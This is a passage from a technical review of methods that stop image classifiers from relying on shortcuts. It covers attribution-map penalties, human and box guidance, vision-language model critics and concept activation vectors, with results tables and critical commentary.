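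| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Output bound and gradient penalty | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Cert-R4 clearly does best on the two decoy datasets. The differences on the real photographs are harder to trust, because the standard deviation between runs was 9.2 points for Cert-R4 on ISIC and 29.2 for Rand-R4 on the plants. Cert-R4's accuracy also depended heavily on the architecture, dropping quickly when the researchers added or removed layers. Adv-R4 did best on the two large pre-trained networks they tested, one for images and one for text, but they report no Cert-R4 results for either.

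Ghitu and colleagues also found that weight decay accounts for much of the success of earlier methods. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods hardly changed with the share of images that had masks, but it fell when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. The masks mattered a little more on Decoy DERM. Researchers who report an improvement from a gradient penalty should therefore also report results with the same weight decay and no penalty.

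This finding complicates one of their own comparisons. They report that as they reduced the share of masks, the older methods deteriorated quickly while Cert-R4 was unaffected until no masks were left. But they also lowered weight decay in proportion to the masks, and Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, so only the older methods lost weight decay as well as masks.

They also tested deliberately flawed masks. Enlarging the masks lowered accuracy the most, because a mask that covers part of the object also penalises the real features. Shifting a mask or putting it in the wrong place lowered accuracy too, while shrinking it had little effect on R4. If annotators are unsure where a tag ends, it is safer to mark too little than too much.

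### CDEP: penalising contributions instead of gradients

Another way round the tanh problem is to penalise how much the shortcut contributes to the output. Rieger and colleagues do this with contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). Contextual decomposition divides each raw class score $g(x)$ into two parts,

$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x),$$

where $\beta$ comes from a chosen set of input elements $S$ and $\gamma$ is everything else. It starts with the input and divides the result of each layer in turn. The penalty for one image is $\lambda\sum_S\|\beta(x_S)-t_S\|_1$, where $t_S$ is the contribution that the set ought to have. For a shortcut, $t_S$ is zero.

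In the tanh model the whole output comes from $x_2$, so $\beta$ is 1 or $-1$ and the penalty is large even though the gradient is flat. The calculation needs only a forward pass, so training avoids second derivatives and uses little extra memory. It also lets a team freeze the early layers of a pre-trained network and retrain only the last ones, which saves more time.

Contextual decomposition needs a rule for dividing the output of a nonlinear unit, and the resulting score can miss some of the shortcut's influence. Suppose that a unit outputs $\max(0,\beta+\gamma)$, where $\beta$ is the shortcut's contribution and $\gamma$ is the rest, and that the method gives the shortcut a score of $\max(0,\beta)$. If $\beta=-1$ and $\gamma=3$, the shortcut scores zero even though it lowers the unit's output from 3 to 2. A network could therefore, in principle, keep using the shortcut in combination with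 other pixels without being penalised.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on the ISIC collection, which has 19,372 images of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign images show a colourful patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To avoid marking patches by hand, they divided each image into segments and selected those whose colour differed clearly from typical Caucasian skin. On darker skin, this rule might well select the skin itself. They then retrained the last layers of a pre-trained network in four ways.

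| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP performed best, but leaving out the patched images worked nearly as well. Tao and Shokri make the general point that if a team already knows the spurious feature, removing it from the data is simpler than penalising it. However, deleting images reduces the training data, and painting over a feature can introduce new artefacts.

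The poor result for the gradient penalty is not a fair measure of the method, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use batches of 16 images and a very low learning rate, and they couldn't search widely for better settings. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* found hardly any difference between the two penalties and ordinary training on skin lesions. On test images with patches, accuracy was 93.0% for ordinary training, 94.2% for the gradient penalty and 92.3% for CDEP. On images without patches, all three were between 87.9% and 88.4%.

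None of these numbers measures the main danger of this shortcut, which is that a network might call a melanoma benign because there is a patch beside it. The collection contains no malignant lesions with patches, so it can't be used to test this without editing the images. Pasting patches into pictures of malignant lesions, as in the edit-and-compare test, would measure the danger directly.

CDEP can also reduce reliance on some shortcuts that occupy the same pixels as the relevant feature. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the test set inverts the colours. A single pixel can reveal colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels but not of groups. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the network still relied heavily on colour. The gradient penalty left accuracy at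 0.2%. Converting the images to greyscale would have solved this toy problem.

### eX2L: shortcut labels instead of masks

It is often much easier to say whether an X-ray came from a certain hospital than to outline every trace of that hospital in the image. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use labels of this kind in place of masks. They train two networks side by side, one to predict the class $y$ and the other to predict the shortcut feature $c$, and penalise them for relying on the same places:

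$$L=\ell_y+\lambda_c\,\ell_c+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(M^y,M^c).$$

The terms $\ell_y$ and $\ell_c$ are the two prediction losses, $M^y$ and $M^c$ are the networks' Grad-CAM maps for the image, and $S$ measures how similar the maps are. Achara and colleagues' OSCAR uses a similar comparison to detect shortcuts, whereas eX2L makes the comparison part of training.

Medina and colleagues treat the gradient-based weights in the Grad-CAM maps as constants when they update the networks, so the penalty's gradient passes only through the activations. This avoids computing second derivatives, but training two networks still takes about twice as long as training one.

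They compared five similarity measures, and the table shows worst-group accuracy for the version that uses the average absolute difference between the maps. GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dog breeds, with backgrounds that change between training and testing.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
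|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% |

The gains over ordinary training are little evidence that the maps help, because ordinary training drew images at random, while eX2L and GroupDRO drew equally from every group. When Medina and colleagues switched eX2L to random drawing in a preliminary test on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy on validation data fell from 85.7% to 53.4% with one similarity measure and from 85.7% to 18.1% with another. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from balanced sampling, which needs the same shortcut labels but no attribution maps.

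GroupDRO is the fairer comparison, and eX2L has a large advantage over it only on the hard version of Spawrious. eX2L's accuracy on that dataset had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs. It also depended heavily on the similarity measure, averaging only 38.0% with one of the other four measures.

Keeping the maps apart makes sense when the shortcut and the object are in different parts of the image. In the CelebA portraits, hair colour is the class and gender is the shortcut, and evidence for both lies in and around the hair. The strict measure in the table therefore penalises the class network for using the right region. Cosine similarity, a more tolerant measure, reached 84.1% on CelebA and matched GroupDRO.

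The networks could also satisfy this penalty without giving up the shortcut. In a Waterbirds image, the class network could rely on the water to the left of the bird and the shortcut network on the water to the right. Their maps would not overlap, but both networks would still depend on the background. The penalty also acts on both networks, so the shortcut network can lower it by moving its own map while the class network stays the same. The high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds suggests that this didn't happen much there, but low overlap between the maps would not have ruled it out.

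## Training models to attend where people do

Penalizing a model for using a shortcut is only possible once someone has found the shortcut. A team can instead mark what should matter, such as the bird in each photograph, and use training to discourage reliance on everything else. This can remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed, provided it lies outside the marked region. However, it also discourages the model from using any legitimate evidence in the surroundings.

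### Filling a box or staying inside it

Drawing a box around an object takes much less work than tracing its exact outline. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses that work with boxes, each added to the usual classification loss. Let $M_p$ be 1 for pixels inside the box and 0 outside, $a_p$ the attribution of pixel $p$ for the true class, $a_p^+$ the positive part of $a_p$, and $n$ the number of pixels. A hat means the values are divided by the largest value in the map.

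- The energy loss is $-\sum_p M_p a_p^+\big/\sum_p a_p^+$, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, with a minus sign so that training increases it.
- The L1 loss is $\frac1n\sum_p|M_p-\hat a_p^+|$, which is zero only if the map is 1 everywhere in the box and 0 everywhere else.
- The inside-only loss is $-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_p M_p\log\hat a_p^+$, where $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the box. It rewards high attribution throughout the box and ignores the rest of the picture.
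- The outside-only loss is $\sum_p(1-M_p)\,\hat a_p^2$, the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues extended to any attribution method.

The differences matter because a box nearly always contains some background. For example, a box might cover four of a map's eight cells, while the object fills only two of those four. The last row of the table adds a watermark outside the box.

| Map | Inside the box | Outside the box | Share inside | L1 | Inside-only | Outside-only |
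|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the object | 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.225 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Fills the box | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fills the box, plus the watermark | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |

The L1 loss is lower for the third map than for the first, although the third model relies on a watermark and the first relies almost entirely on the object. The inside-only loss doesn't penalize reliance on the watermark. The energy and outside-only losses are lower for the first map than for the third, and neither penalizes a model for ignoring the empty corners of the box.

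The energy loss has its own weaknesses. It depends on the share of positive attribution inside the box, so a network can improve it by raising the attributions there without reducing those on the watermark. Multiplying the inside values in the third row by ten raises the share from 0.80 to 0.98, but the watermark contributes as much to the score as before. The loss also counts only positive attributions for the true class, so a network could, in principle, keep using water as evidence against "landbird". That would help it choose "waterbird" without adding anything to the map for "waterbird".

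### What boxes achieved

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned networks on PASCAL VOC and on MS COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs. Both datasets contain pictures with several kinds of object, so to save time the researchers guided the map of only one randomly chosen class per picture. They measured classification with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, and examined the full range of trade-offs between F1 and map quality.

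The energy loss gave the best compromise when they judged maps by the share of attribution inside the box, and the L1 loss did best when they judged maps by overlap with the full box. This is unsurprising because each loss was scored on almost the same quantity it optimises. A fairer test used the exact object outlines available for some of the VOC pictures. For every model they tried, training with the energy loss put a larger share of the attribution inside the box on the object itself than training with the L1 loss did.

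The attribution method made a large difference to guidance at the level of pixels. The best results came from B-cos networks, which compute each output as a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that depend on the image, so each pixel's contribution can be read off exactly. One such network reached a share of 71.7% with an F1 score of 79.4%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with gradient times input reached a share of at most 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. In the last layer, where maps are coarse, guidance improved the maps of every type of network. Guiding a middle layer of a B-cos network improved its pixel maps about as much as guiding the pixels directly, and training ran 1.7 times as fast.

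Training needed few boxes, and they could be imprecise. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training pictures (25 pictures), the share of attribution inside the box rose by up to 23 percentage points and F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the pictures worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% barely changed the results with the energy loss but made those with the L1 loss clearly worse. This is expected, because the L1 loss trains the network to fill the whole box.

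None of this measures reliance on a shortcut, so Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a harder version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training picture. They drew boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the pictures. They also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and should rely on the region outside the box.

| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Backgrounds, worst group | Backgrounds, overall |
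|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

The gains in both directions are good evidence that the network followed the masks, because a general preference for objects would have made it worse at classifying backgrounds. A 13-point gain on the worst group is a good result for about fifty boxes. But the network still misclassifies 44% of waterbirds on land, so it still depends heavily on the background.

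On the ordinary VOC and COCO test sets, more attention to the object mostly came with lower F1, although some networks improved on both. In both the training and test pictures, a bicycle is more likely when a person is present, so training a network to ignore the person removes a useful clue. Whether this helps or hurts in practice depends on whether the clue holds where people use the model, which can't be determined from the bounding boxes.

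### ClickMe: recording what people find important

A box marks every part of an object equally, but people recognise a cat mostly by its face. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected finer markings with an online game called ClickMe. The game showed each player an ImageNet photograph with its class name, and the player painted over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A neural network received only the painted parts, and the round ended when it named the object correctly or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and the best players won gift cards.

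Over nearly eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images. They nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and preferred the front, wheels and cockpit of vehicles. Players largely agreed with one another, though far from perfectly. Two players' maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images.

Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players had learned what helped the game's network rather than what helps people. The 200 most active players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first. In a separate experiment, people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They reached their best accuracy when they saw the 6% of pixels that ranked as most important in ClickMe. When pixels were ranked by maps of where people's gaze is drawn in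 free viewing, they needed the whole picture to reach their best accuracy.

To train with these maps, the researchers added attention modules to a ResNet-50. An attention module computes a mask from the network's activations and multiplies the activations by it, which strengthens some places and weakens others. The loss compares the mask $A^l$ in layer $l$ with the human map $R^l$, resized to fit:

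$$L=\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_l\left\|\frac{R^l}{\|R^l\|_2}-\frac{A^l}{\|A^l\|_2}\right\|_2 .$$

Dividing by the norms removes overall strength, so only the pattern counts. The mask is part of the network's own calculation, so this differs from training on an attribution map computed afterwards. The table shows results for networks trained from scratch on the ClickMe images alone, and for networks trained on all of ImageNet, where about 16% of the images had a human map.

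| Network | Accuracy, ClickMe images | Agreement with human maps | Accuracy, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3% | 44% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on human maps, no attention module | 38.7% | 31% | not tested |
| With attention modules | 46.1% | 64% | 72.7% |
| With attention modules, trained on boxes | 41.9% | 76% | 72.8% |
| With attention modules, trained on human maps | 50.7% | 89% | 73.8% |

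The agreement score is a percentage of the agreement between people. Boxes drawn around the painted areas lowered accuracy on the small dataset, so the detail in the human maps helped somewhat. On all of ImageNet, the maps raised accuracy by about one point. The attention modules account for much of the gain over the plain ResNet-50, and applying the human maps to a network without these modules hardly helped.

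These accuracies were measured on images much like the training images. They show that human maps can help a network learn, especially when data are scarce, but a network could gain a point of accuracy on such images and still rely on all the same shortcuts.

### The neural harmonizer

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the ClickMe maps without attention modules. Their method, the neural harmonizer, compares the human map $\phi$ with the network's input gradient $g(x)$ and can therefore work with any differentiable network:

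$$L=\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\big[z(P_i(g(x)))\big]^+-\big[z(P_i(\phi))\big]^+\Big\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2 .$$

$P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, so the comparison covers both fine detail and rough layout. The function $z$ subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. For the map $(0,0,0,4)$, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the result is $(0,0,0,1.73)$. The map $(0,0,0,40)$ gives the same result, so a network can't lower the loss by shrinking all its gradients.

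Keeping only the positive part sets any below-average attribution to zero, which counts as a perfect match wherever the human map is also zero. The harmonizer therefore doesn't penalize a tag on a flat part of the network's output curve, and neither does the ordinary gradient penalty.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet, using the human maps where they existed. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between a network's gradient map and the human map, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players. The vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two of the three convolutional networks improved similarly, and the third became much more aligned but barely more accurate.

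Alignment with ClickMe maps rose partly because the networks were trained on maps of the same kind. Some of the transformer's gain in accuracy could also come from the training recipe rather than the human maps. The researchers checked that two of the convolutional networks matched their published accuracy when trained with the same recipe and no human maps, but they mention no such check for the transformer, which benefited most.

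A test against human behaviour is more convincing. Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture showed an animal, varying how much of the important area was visible, and gave networks the same pictures. As more of the area appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although the loss did not train it to match their accuracy.

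### Does accuracy pull models away from people?

The same paper reports that, across 84 networks, alignment with human maps rose with ImageNet accuracy at first and then fell. DenseNet-121 was the best aligned, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22% alignment, no more than a much simpler network with 63% accuracy. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into one blob near the centre of the picture and used it for every image. Only half of the networks matched individual human maps better than the blob did.

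The experiment with partly visible pictures showed a similar trade-off without using gradients, so the trade-off is unlikely to come only from flaws in gradient maps, which can be noisy or highlight places that carry no information. The cause is still unknown. Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks may have passed human accuracy by using features that people don't use, or that they may exploit more of the shortcuts in ImageNet. Only the second would be a fault, and the alignment score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

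Later evidence is mixed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) extended the comparison to 135 networks and to the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. It concluded that networks built for accuracy were becoming worse models of that area too, and it describes the harmonizer as a partial solution.

A small comparison in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) points the other way, although it measured something else. The paper computed LRP-type maps for three vision transformers and a newer version of ConvNeXt before any guidance, and compared the maps with the outlines of the objects. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet had maps that classified more pixels correctly as object or background, from 72.2% for the least accurate network to 79.3% for the most accurate. A second measure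 of agreement rose in the same order, but a third, the overlap between map and outline, showed no trend.

Four networks are too few to refute a trend across 84, and an object's outline doesn't show which part people find most informative. A network that relies on a dog's fur uses features inside the outline, but not the same ones as people who look at the face. It seems that accurate networks often rely on different features than people do, and that these features aren't necessarily in the background.

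### Smoothness and sparsity as guidance

An attribution prior asks for a general property of the map, such as smoothness, and needs no marking of any image. In 2021 Erion and colleagues proposed several. For images, they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{u,v}|a_{u+1,v}-a_{u,v}|+|a_{u,v+1}-a_{u,v}| .$$

For a single row of pixels, the map $(0,1,1,1,0)$ costs 2 and the speckled map $(1,0,1,0,1)$ costs 4. For tables of measurements, they rewarded models that concentrate attribution on a few features. The measure was the Gini coefficient, better known from statistics on income:

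$$G=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\big||a_i|-|a_j|\big|}{2n\sum_i|a_i|}.$$

With four features, $G$ is 0 if all have equal attribution and 0.75 if one has all the attribution. Erion and colleagues wanted networks that withstand noise and learn from small datasets, and these priors suit that purpose. Rao and colleagues class the priors as indirect regularisation, in contrast to explicit guidance from people.

Penalties that favor smooth or sparse attribution maps are a poor choice for removing shortcuts. A watermark is compact, so a map that highlights only the watermark is both smooth and sparse. In the two-feature example, the best model that uses only the shortcut has a squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the best model that uses only the real feature. A strong sparsity penalty would therefore make the model drop the real feature and keep the shortcut.

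### Corrections from an expert

Useful guidance has to come from a person or other source with knowledge of the task. These sources differ in cost and in the kinds of errors they introduce.

| Source of guidance | What someone has to provide | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | A rectangle around the object in a small share of the images | Background inside the box, valid context outside it |
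| Recorded attention | Markings from many people on many images | Parts that people notice, when other parts are informative too |
| Corrections by an expert | A judgement on one explanation at a time | A misleading map, or images with the shortcut that never reach the expert |
| A vision-language model | Class names or short descriptions, and computing time | The same mistake on every image of a class |

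Players can mark cats and cars, but few people can mark a diseased leaf or an arthritic knee. In 2019 Teso and Kersting proposed to use an expert's time sparingly by letting the expert react to the model's explanations:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples available so far.
2. Choose an unlabelled example and show the expert the model's prediction together with an explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the expert corrects it. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks that part.
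4. Make copies of the example with other content in the marked part, keep the label, and add them to the training data.
5. Retrain and start again.

The copies in step 4 break the link between the irrelevant part and the label. They work with any model, including those without gradients. With a neural network, the expert's marking can instead serve as the mask for a gradient penalty.

Schramowski and colleagues used this kind of loop in 2020 to detect a fungal disease on sugar beet leaves. Their network predicted the disease well, but its maps had high scores outside the plant tissue, such as on the gel under the leaf samples. The plant scientists saw that this made no biological sense. Training with corrections moved the high scores to the leaf. Experts can often rule out the wrong evidence even when the right evidence is hard to describe. A biologist can reject the gel, for example, without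 knowing which spots on the leaf reveal the disease.

The choice of example in step 2 matters because methods that save labelling effort usually pick examples on which the model is undecided, while a shortcut tends to make a model confident. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, measured this effect on knee X-rays, where hospital tags served as a shortcut. The tag appeared in 56% of the images on which the network was most confident, 25% of a random sample, and only 2% of the images on which it was most undecided. An expert who reviewed only the undecided cases would therefore almost never have seen the shortcut.

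### Vision-language models as guides

Vision-language models process pictures and text together, so they can find the region that matches a word such as "bird". This makes a mask for every training image affordable. Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, used such masks in a method called Right for the Right Regions. A guiding model built on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, first produces a map of the object for each image. The map, scaled to sum to 1, gives a distribution $P$ over the cells of the classifier's last convolutional layer. The classifier's own map of evidence for the true class gives a second distribution $Q$, and the loss is

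$$L=\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c}P_c\log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}.$$

The second term is large wherever the guide has marked a cell but the classifier has little evidence, so this loss is one of those that push the network to fill the region. Yang scales the evidence to lie between 0 and 1 and then takes a softmax, so no cell can receive more than $e\approx2.72$ times as much of $Q$ as another. If the bird covers 12 of 49 cells, even a map that lies perfectly on the bird puts only 47% of $Q$ there. The loss therefore can't reach zero, but it still decreases as the evidence moves towards the bird.

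The table gives worst-group accuracy. GALS is an earlier method that uses CLIP's maps with a gradient penalty. AFR uses no maps and retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the network gets wrong. In the red meat task, the network identifies which of five meat dishes a photograph shows, with noisy training pictures and clean test pictures. The groups are the five dishes in this task and the ten digits in Decoy MNIST.

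| Dataset | Ordinary training | GALS | AFR | Right for the Right Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 0.0% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Waterbirds | 71.2% | 76.0% | 90.4% | 87.1% |
| Waterbirds-100 | 40.3% | 57.2% | 38.4% | 84.8% |
| Red meat | 48.0% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 60.9% |

On ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures break the pattern between bird and background, reweighting those pictures did better than training with attribution maps. The case for this type of training is strongest on Waterbirds-100, where there are no such pictures to reweight and only guidance about image regions can correct the shortcut.

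Two details weaken it. Yang tuned every method on a Waterbirds validation set in which each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, and a team with fully biased data would not have such a set. The guide also received a list of background words, which for Decoy MNIST included "corner" and "patch", so someone had in effect already identified the shortcut.

The order of training mattered a great deal. Yang trained the classifier on labels first and added the map term later. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 63.4% with both terms from the start and 44.6% with the map term first. Yang also swapped components between the new method and GALS. The new loss and schedule with GALS's maps reached 72.6% or 76.2%, depending on the version of CLIP, while GALS's loss with the new maps reached only 40.9%. On red meat, however, the new maps helped more than the new loss.

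Koebler and colleagues come close to automating the expert's review by using a vision-language model to evaluate the classifier's existing attribution maps. They take the training images on which the classifier is most confident and divide the positive attribution in each map into a few clusters. They give GPT-4o the image, the clusters, the correct label and an expert's short description of the class. They prompt it to explain whether each cluster is relevant, and a second call converts each explanation to yes or no. The rejected clusters become the mask for a gradient penalty.

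The critic raised worst-group accuracy on the knee X-rays by an average of 16 points over seven runs, without reducing overall accuracy. Training on groups of equal size raised worst-group accuracy more, but it reduced overall accuracy considerably and requires a label for the tag on each image. The critic also improved worst-group accuracy on photographs of skin lesions. That test included malignant lesions with a coloured patch beside them, the dangerous case that earlier tests on the same collection had left out.

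In a study, 18 participants with experience in data science and medical images agreed with the model's choice of clusters 88% of the time. They found the maps after training closer to what they expected in 86% of cases, but this measures how plausible the maps seem, not what drives the classifier's output.

### When the guiding model is wrong

A guide doesn't have to be good at the task. Used directly as a classifier, CLIP got only 43.8% of the worst group right on Waterbirds-100, yet CLIP-based maps raised another network's accuracy on that group to 84.8%. Finding a bird is easier than telling a waterbird from a landbird, and a model that confuses the two can still locate the bird.

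Scattered errors in the guiding maps also do little harm. Yang inverted 15% of the maps, so that they marked the background instead of the object. Worst-group accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.0% on Waterbirds-100 and from 60.9% to 59.4% on red meat, both within the variation between runs. The other 85% of the maps evidently outweighed the inverted ones. Yang warns that if the maps err in the same way on every image, the classifier may learn the error. The test didn't cover that case.

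Koebler and colleagues compared three critics on the knee X-rays. A critic's accuracy is the share of the clusters it rejected that contained part of a tag.

| Critic | Accuracy of its rejections | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

More accurate critics gave larger gains, although the last two differ by less than the variation between runs. Even a critic whose rejections were mostly wrong gave some improvement. But this measure of accuracy doesn't count the tags that a critic failed to reject, and the average gain was measured on a shortcut that any careful reader of X-rays would spot. A critic that wrongly rejected the same part of the joint in every image would teach the network to ignore that part.

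Elisha and colleagues train classifiers to attend to specific features rather than whole objects. They ask GPT-4o-mini for visible features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings", have another model find these in the image, and train the classifier so that its attribution map highlights them. They used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because standard networks fail on them, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points for the classes used in training and 8.0 for the others. On ObjectNet, which varies background and viewpoint, the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points. The similar gains on classes not used in training suggest that the networks learned something general about where to look.

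Most of that benefit didn't depend on the detailed features. Whole-object masks raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 24.1%, and feature masks raised it to 26.1%. That two-point difference is no larger than the discrepancy between two figures Elisha and colleagues report for what seems to be the same feature-based model, 26.1% and 24.1%. The difference was clearer on the ordinary ImageNet test, where whole-object masks lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and feature masks raised it by 1.0. Removing the part of the loss that suppresses attribution outside the mask lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by five points. Removing the part that rewards attribution inside the mask made no difference there, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on other sets.

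The feature masks may preserve ordinary accuracy because they can include things outside the object. Elisha and colleagues count a branch as valid evidence for a lorikeet and water as valid evidence for a duck, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that human regions exclude useful context. On Waterbirds, however, water is the shortcut, so a language model that lists it as a feature of ducks would protect what the training is supposed to remove. The language model can list what usually appears with a duck, but only the people who will use the classifier know whether it needs to recognise ducks on land.

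## Removing a shortcut from a model's internal representation

Masks and boxes mark places in a picture, so they can't separate a shortcut from an object that covers the same pixels. If one hospital's X-rays are brighter than another's, a mask for the brightness has to cover the whole image, and penalising attribution inside it discourages the network from using the bones too. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, tested this case on hand X-rays by brightening training images from a single age group, moving every pixel 30% of the way to white. A standard network, VGG-16, then predicted the age group correctly for 78.8% of normal test images but only 49.8% of brightened ones. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, with a mask over the whole image, left both figures unchanged.

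A network may represent brightness as a direction in its internal activations, even though brightness isn't confined to one region of the image. Several methods look for that direction and either remove it or train the network to ignore it.

### Computing a concept activation vector

Choose a layer of the network and let $a(x)$ be the list of activations that it produces for image $x$. A concept activation vector $v$ is a direction in the space of these activations that stands for the shortcut. Computing it takes four steps:

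1. Collect images with the shortcut and images without it, preferably from the same class.
2. Run them through the network and record $a(x)$ for each.
3. Find the direction that leads from the activations without the shortcut to those with it.
4. Scale this direction to length 1.

The images need only a yes-or-no label for the shortcut, which can come from a person or from SpRAy's clusters.

Computing the vector from images of a single class keeps the difference between classes out of it. In the version of the ISIC skin lesion data used in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), all 5,526 training images with a coloured patch are benign, while 1,571 of the 7,885 without a patch, or 20%, are malignant. If the effects of patch and diagnosis add up, a vector computed by comparing all images with a patch to all images without one would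 contain a fifth of the difference between benign and malignant lesions. Removing that vector would also remove some information about the diagnosis. Comparing only benign images with and without a patch avoids this.

For the third step, the original method from 2018 trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses its weights as the vector. Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations and the shortcut label $t$, which is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not:

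$$h=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t(x)-\bar t\,\big)=n\,p\,(1-p)\,(\mu^+-\mu^-).$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $p$ is the fraction of them that contain the shortcut, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the mean activations with and without it. The covariance vector therefore points from one mean to the other.

Classifier weights can point away from the shortcut's direction if one neuron acts as a suppressor. For example, a layer might have two neurons, $a_1=t+d$ and $a_2=d$, where $t$ is the shortcut signal and $d$ is variation unrelated to it. The best classifier for $t$ computes $a_1-a_2$, which cancels $d$, so its weights point along $(1,-1)$. But the shortcut changes only the first neuron, so its true direction is $(1,0)$. The covariance vector also points along $(1,0)$, because the covariance of $a_2$ with $t$ is zero. If the direction $(1,-1)$ is removed, the shortcut still shifts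 the activations by $(0.5,0.5)$ per unit of $t$, and later layers can still respond to it.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives this explanation for why classifier weights diverge from the true direction, and two sets of measurements support it. Dreyer and colleagues added known shortcuts to images and computed the cosine similarity between the average change in activations and each vector. For VGG-16, the similarity was above 0.9 for covariance vectors and below 0.6 for vectors from several kinds of linear classifier or regression.

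*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) provides the second set of measurements, which are lower. It used a ResNet-18 and computer-drawn birds, some with a green box added. Vectors computed from ordinary training images had a similarity to the true change of 0.56 with the covariance-type method and 0.04 with classifier weights. Using pairs of images that differed only in the box raised these values to 0.82 and 0.10. For a light reflection added to skin images, even such pairs gave only 0.62 and 0.34. Part of the mismatch may come from how the true change is measured, since a box that covers a bird's beak also changes how strongly the network responds to the beak.

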